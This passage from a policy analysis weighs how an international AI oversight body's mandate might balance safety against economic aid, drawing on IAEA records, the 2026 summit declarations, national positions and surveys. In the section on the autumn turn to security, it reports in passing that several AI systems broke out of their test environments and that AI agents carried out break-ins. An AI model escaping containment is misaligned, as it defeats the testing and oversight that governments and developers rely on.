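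Tamar Gutner's *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance* (2005) attributes poor results partly to the governments that set the tasks. She examined the World Bank's attempts to protect the environment while lending for development. Member states had given the Bank complex tasks that could conflict, a practice she calls "antinomic delegation", and its results fell short of its promises. A reviewer who blames only the staff can therefore miss a fault in the mandate.

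Good drafting has limits too. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall compared the performance of international organisations, using donor governments' evaluations and a survey of staff. Organisations performed better when they were independent in practice from states pursuing narrow national interests. Formal rules didn't guarantee that independence, which depended more on alliances with partners such as non-governmental organisations and on technical work that governments found hard to control. Donors' ratings may partly reflect what donors like, and a comparison at one point in time can't fully establish cause. Still, the result is a good reason to give outside scientists and civil society groups a formal role in an AI body, so that they can notice and object when a government interferes.

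### Signs of failure and clauses against them

A reviewer can check for four signs of failure without access to secret files, provided the mandate requires the body to publish the figures.

| Sign | What to check | The IAEA's record | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal has no money | Money received as a share of money planned, for each goal | The aid fund reached 95 per cent of its target in 2024 | Each goal gets a minimum share of compulsory dues |
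| Reviews never reject a project | Proposals refused or changed, and what reviewers saw | The Board refused Arak, but US experts saw only titles for 97 per cent of proposals | No vote until reviewers have had the full proposal for 90 days |
| Members add tasks without money | Share of each task's cost that has no regular funding | 85 per cent for nuclear security in 2026 | No new task without a cost estimate, a source of money and an end date |
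| Benefits continue after violations | Time between a finding and a suspension | 17 months for Iran | Risky benefits stop after 60 days unless the board votes to continue them |

A body's total income may not show that one of its goals is unfunded. The IAEA sometimes approves projects that its aid fund can't afford, and they wait until a donor chooses to pay. A reviewer should therefore count the waiting projects as well as the money received. Guaranteeing a programme a minimum share of dues also has a drawback, because the programme keeps its money even if it achieves little. The GAO found that the IAEA's indicators didn't measure whether aid met countries' needs. They didn't track, for example, how many more cancer patients received treatment. Members should therefore review the programme's results every few years and decide whether to renew its guaranteed share.

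A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, since most proposals may be harmless. If 1 per cent of proposals are dangerous, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 include none. For the first 300 the chance is about 5 per cent, so the body should explain a record with no rejections or changes by then. The rate may also be low because reviewers persuade applicants to withdraw bad proposals early. The mandate should require the body to publish the number of withdrawals and changes, and to give written reasons whenever it approves a project that its safety staff opposed.

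Rules against unfunded tasks could prevent a quick response to a new danger. To avoid this, the mandate could let the director fund urgent work from a small reserve for up to a year, after which the members would have to fund it themselves or end it. Members that wanted to continue the work would then have to pay more or say which other work should shrink.

The clause on violations changes what happens when the board can't agree. If a 35-member board splits 17 to 17 with one member absent, aid continues under the IAEA's rule, because suspending it requires a majority. Under the clause in the table, the same vote stops the aid.

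An automatic stop should cover chips, model access and money paid to the government, but the retraining grant should be handled separately. The call-centre workers weren't responsible for hiding the data centre, and cutting off their courses would put little pressure on a government that cares more about its AI programme. The mandate could have the ILO or another outside organisation pay the $20 million directly to the training colleges, instead of sending it through the government.

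## What governments, companies and the public would accept

A mandate fails if the states it depends on refuse to sign it or pay for it. Since early 2025, governments have stated their views on AI in speeches and joint statements and, less often, in votes and budgets. Votes and budgets deserve more weight, because they show what a government will openly oppose and which goals it will give something up for. Speeches and signatures on voluntary texts commit it to little or nothing.

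### From New Delhi to Shanghai

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had a mostly economic agenda. Trustworthy AI is only one of the seven principles in its declaration, which also include skills, wider access to AI resources and economic growth. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. The United States and China both endorsed it.

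The declaration required very little of anyone, since its two main practical proposals, a shared collection of tools for testing AI and a charter on access to basic AI resources, are voluntary. Companies promised more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure, but investors expect a return, so this money will tend to bypass the poorest countries. The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026) welcomed the summit as a gain for poorer countries. That fairly describes the agenda, but the declaration gives those countries nothing they could demand.

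Safety had a larger place at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI could become a "great equalizer", but that thorough testing and clear legal responsibility had to come first, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A United Nations transcript shows that an official of the UN's industrial development agency spoke instead about preventing a wider divide in skills, data and computing power. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before. Many of them have no frontier developers to regulate, so they had more reason to ask about access.

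Ten days later in Shanghai, Guterres put AI capacity in developing countries first, safety standards second and the environment third. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he wanted those countries able to build AI systems with their own data, languages and expertise. The change of order from Geneva may reflect the audience. China was launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping presented as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

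*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African states among WAICO's 29 founders. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The organisation's objectives cover wider access to AI and safe AI. RCC, a regional communications body, summarises its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. A poorer country could benefit from all three functions, although none involves inspections or payments.

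### The turn to security in the autumn

After several AI systems broke out of their test environments, governments began to ask for something closer to a security-only body. On 21 September, Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission initially signed. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

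The call's one economic condition is that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. An international body could meet that condition without a fund by estimating each safety rule's cost to poorer countries. The signers also want every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which is capacity-building for safety.

The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI uses the weak verb "explore". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds and makes no test compulsory. According to cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a world treaty would take years while companies carried on, and that the European Union and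 the United States could already enforce existing laws against them. This objection is strong for break-ins that are already illegal, but weaker for a country such as Kenya, whose courts have little power over a developer in California.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November is narrower. France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The signers promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, focusing especially on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection and to warn each other of serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar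 la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers agreed to have ways to shut down their systems.

The Paris Call mentions economic growth only as a reason to make AI safe enough to adopt. Its closest thing to an economic remedy is a promise by governments to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. That could help a hacked bank in Bridgetown, but it would not help call-centre workers in Manila who lose work to AI.

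A summit in Paris had produced a much broader text in February 2025, 21 months before the 2026 Paris Call. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the Prime Minister's Office, covered digital divides, market concentration and the environment, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China and India among the 58 signers. The Paris Call had six states as first signers, and neither China nor India was among them, but its narrower text brought in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

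The new promises may turn out to be empty too. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that voluntary standards had failed before (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). President Macron has since argued, in a message to the Bridgetown summit, that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market, dpa-AFX reports.

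### How the Bridgetown call ranks its goals

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. In his address, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for AI risk management "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In the call they issued at the close, he and Prime Minister Mia Mottley asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework, which a government could do by attending a meeting, without developing one.

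Safety comes first in both. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that independent examiners would check advanced models and governments would report serious incidents across borders. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. He described it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

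Capacity-building mostly serves that aim. Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. According to WAM (2026), Guterres spoke of helping countries test AI safety in local conditions. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* says the fund he proposed would help them build the skills and institutions to oversee AI. But in Shanghai he had talked about the ability to build AI. Training inspectors and training developers are very different uses of the same money, so a drafter shouldn't treat "capacity-building" as a settled goal.

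Of the four widths of mandate, the Bridgetown call is closest to security only, but it also includes aid. Guterres did not make that aid depend on following the framework, so the call doesn't fit security with inducements. It also doesn't give economic goals equal rank, although one of the summit's roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and languages.

| Text, 2026 | Who signed or issued it | Main safety content | Main economic content |
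|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | 88 countries and organisations | Voluntary collection of testing tools | Voluntary charter on access |
| WAICO agreement, July | 29 states at first | Safe AI as an aim; technical standards | Wider access; open-source software |
| Norway–Finland call, September | 20 states and the European Commission at first | Compulsory tests; a possible institution | Don't widen the gap in benefits |
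| Paris Call, November | 6 states and 10 companies at first | Shared evaluations, warnings, shutdown | Clearer liability for large-scale damage |
| Bridgetown call, November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Risk management framework | Proposed fund with no named donors |

### What each government wants

The United States opposes international control of AI whether the body is narrow or broad. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). In February, the United States also voted against approving the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, although the panel can only write reports. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

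The American record suggests that economic goals are not the main obstacle to US support. The United States refused the broad Paris statement in 2025, endorsed the equally broad New Delhi Declaration a year later, and then did not join either security text in the autumn. It may have accepted the New Delhi Declaration because the text relied on "industry-led voluntary measures". Trump has also preferred a voluntary approach at home, where technology executives agreed to a safety code in September. But the Paris statement was voluntary too, so the wording and the politics at the time probably also mattered.

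Washington does take part in some security talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris video conference on 9 November, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. In September, senior American and Chinese leaders pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The two frontier AI states could still make a deal without any new body.

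China says it wants a broad mandate. In Shanghai, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but he also opposed stretching national security and placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Those remarks are easy to read as a complaint about American limits on chip exports, so China might see a security-only body as a way to justify such limits. China has not signed the Norway–Finland call or the Paris Call.

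European governments now put more emphasis on security, though their speeches still mention access. The presidents of the Commission and several member states signed the Norway–Finland call, while France led a separate one. The list of participants in the Paris conference included no official EU representative, even though the EU has its own AI law. A drafter can count on European support for testing and incident reports, but can't assume that Europe will negotiate as a single party.

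India used its summit to promote access. It was not among the first signers of either security text, but that is only weak evidence that it opposes them. Both texts stayed open to new signers, and a government may wait to see who else joins.

African governments have backed almost every initiative on offer. Kenya and South Africa joined the Norway–Finland call, ten African states helped to found WAICO, and the African Union Commission endorsed the 2025 Paris statement. Signing several texts makes sense for a country that doesn't know which one will bring money or influence. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the Norway–Finland call, so membership of a Chinese-led organisation doesn't rule out support for a separate safety body.

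The best evidence of what small island states would accept comes from Barbados. Prime Minister Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Her demand for a way to switch off a foreign model is more about control than income. A security-only body that gave Barbados a vote and emergency powers might meet much of that demand, though she can't speak for other islands.

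### Promises and budgets

Governments have offered far more support than money. By Gill's count, 32 states and the Commission had signed the Norway–Finland call by late November, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donor for the UN's proposed $3 billion fund. Canada, which signed both security texts, announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian AI company Cohere and $150 million for the researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Both may be good uses of public money, but neither compensates other countries.

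China's offer is more concrete but still small. Even if each of the 5,000 training places Xi promised cost $10,000, an assumed price, the total would be only $50 million.

Development aid, however, fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the steepest yearly fall on record, according to OECD figures reported by Common Dreams. The United States cut its aid by 57 per cent and Germany by 17 per cent. The following year Germany's chancellor signed the call not to widen the gap in AI's benefits. The call asks for no money, so he could sign it without contradicting the aid cut, which shows how little the clause commits anyone to.

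### Companies and campaign groups

Leading AI companies disagree about safety rules more than about redistribution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want development to continue at full speed.

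Companies have commercial reasons to sign a security text. Common tests could spare them from repeating the work in every country, and clear liability rules make their costs more predictable. They also gain from some economic goals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI had to spread faster in the Global South, which would also bring Microsoft customers. This support doesn't extend to paying countries for lost exports. The levy and public wealth fund that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI have suggested would send money to a company's home government or that country's citizens.

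Campaign groups divide along the same line as governments. LawZero and SaferAI, which work on the dangers of advanced systems, signed the Paris Call. Two coalitions from developing countries, GDJF and GSA, argue that AI's present course has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", as Third World Network reports. In their statement, which CIPESA reproduces in part, they describe how the South supplies labour, minerals, energy and water to an industry whose wealth goes elsewhere. They want a larger share of the benefits and of decision-making, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. A body that only tested models would not address most of that complaint. Campaign groups can press delegations, but they have no votes in a treaty negotiation.

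### What surveys show about paying

In surveys, voters in rich countries are more willing to share money abroad than their governments' budgets suggest. For *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* (2023), the economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries and then 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The second survey described a worldwide limit on carbon emissions whose proceeds would give every adult on Earth about $30 a month. It also gave the likely cost in each respondent's own country, which was about $85 a month for a typical American. Among the Europeans, 76 per cent supported the plan, as did 54 per cent of the Americans.

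People might have said so to look generous. To test this, the economists gave some respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any one of them. They found no sign that people had been pretending. But sincerely supporting a plan in a survey is different from paying taxes for it, and this plan was also meant to limit climate change, which benefits the people who pay.

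Support falls when people are asked to contribute from their own income. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They found that 89 per cent wanted their government to do more about global warming, while 69 per cent said they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month. The gap between stated support and actual payment is probably wider than these 20 points, because those who said they would contribute did not have to pay.

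Misunderstanding accounts for some of the resistance. In a poll that the American health research group KFF published in early 2025, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took 26 per cent of the federal budget. The true share is about 1 per cent. The proportion who thought the country spent too much on aid fell from 58 to 34 per cent after respondents heard this, but the government still went ahead with the aid cuts that year.

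Voters are unlikely to oppose the UN's AI fund because of its cost. At $3 billion, it comes to about $2 for each of the roughly 1.4 billion people in high-income countries. Those countries' governments may see no electoral reward for paying it, though. Replacing a large share of several countries' lost exports would cost far more and be harder to ask for.

### What surveys show about international rules

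Public support for international AI rules is broad. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Asked who should provide it, 76 per cent expected international laws. The surveys ran online, so in poorer countries they reached mainly people with good internet access. They took place in late 2024 and early 2025, before the break-ins by AI agents.

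Public trust in AI regulation depends partly on who regulates. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, with more than 28,000 respondents outside the United States, the Pew Research Center asked how much people trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A body that seemed to be controlled by the United States or China could therefore have trouble winning public confidence, even if its safety work was excellent.

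None of these surveys asked people to choose between a security-only body and one that also pays countries for losses. Anyone who combines the 76 per cent support for international laws with the majorities for sharing money is assuming that the same people would support both in one treaty. A better survey question would state the tax cost, name the likely recipients and offer the security-only body as an alternative.

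### Bargaining as a group

Poorer states can try to demand the money if rich countries' voters and governments won't volunteer it. Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij argued in Tech Policy Press in April 2025 that these states should coordinate their claims on AI's benefits. They wrote that if benefit sharing were left to the United States and China, it would probably work like foreign aid, as a way to win allies, and would concentrate power further.

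Wiaterek and Snoeij suggested looking for "champions" with something to withhold. Their main example is India, which was already OpenAI's second-largest market and a key growth market for Google. India might use that position to demand access to advanced models and the means to develop them locally. They also saw possible uses for regional alliances, but presented all of these ideas as research questions rather than a negotiating plan.

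A group of countries can get more than its members can separately. Suppose four East African countries want a developer to test its model properly in Swahili, which would cost the developer $60 million. The developer earns $30 million in profit from each country. If one country threatens to close its market, the developer will give up that $30 million rather than pay for the tests. If all four make the threat together, refusing would cost the developer $120 million, so it does better to pay for the tests.

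The developer can respond by offering private discounts. If two countries take them and leave the group, the other two are worth only $60 million, and the developer no longer gains by agreeing. A large country such as India has the most to offer a group and also the best chance of a good deal on its own. Members would therefore need to commit in advance, for instance through common purchasing rules.

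A country that carries out a threat to close its market also hurts itself. Capable open models reduce that harm, because hospitals and ministries would have an alternative. Owning a scarce resource doesn't guarantee a good deal. Global Voices' *The AI divide* (2025) notes that many African countries have minerals that chipmakers need but lack the expertise and negotiating power to get good terms, and compares them with the continent's oil producers.

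Macron's proposal to tie market access to safety principles uses the same kind of pressure. If European states can make safe behaviour a condition of sale, a group of poorer states can set conditions on price, language testing or notice before a supplier cuts off access. WAICO is less suited to organising this because its leading member is a major supplier.

### Who would probably join

The second column of the next table lists what governments have done. The last two columns are conjecture, because no government has yet had to accept or refuse a treaty of either kind. "Broad body" here means one whose richer members have to pay for AI's economic harms.

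| State or group | Evidence so far | Security-only body (conjecture) | Broad body with compulsory payments (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against the UN panel's members; signed neither autumn text | Unlikely at present; a deal with China could change that | Very unlikely |
| China | Founded WAICO; signed neither autumn text | Possible if the United States also accepts inspections | Might join but resist paying as a rich country |
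| France and other EU states | Many signed one or both autumn texts | Likely | Divided, mainly over cost |
| India | Hosted the New Delhi summit; not a first signer in the autumn | Uncertain | Likely if it receives more than it pays |
| Kenya and South Africa | Signed the Norway–Finland call | Likely | Very likely |
| Barbados | Co-hosted the Bridgetown summit | Likely if it gets a vote | Very likely |

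The 32 states behind the Norway–Finland call are the best available guess at a security-only body's first members. Even if all of them joined, most frontier development would happen outside their territory, because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power. The body could reach some of it through companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to outside evaluation in the Paris Call, and members could deny market access to developers that refused it. But the American government might object, or forbid its companies to share sensitive results.

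A body with a broad mandate would probably attract more countries but fewer donors. The 88 endorsements in New Delhi show only that a broad agenda has wide support when endorsing it is free. If only European countries, Canada and a few others paid, they would have to cover losses caused partly by American and Chinese companies, and their parliaments could reasonably question that arrangement.

Dropping economic goals would therefore remove one American objection but not the main one, which is to international control itself. Compulsory payments would make it even harder for an American government to change its mind. Helping countries build safety capacity is much less likely to have that effect, because incident reports from Kenya are useful to the United States whether or not it belongs to the body.
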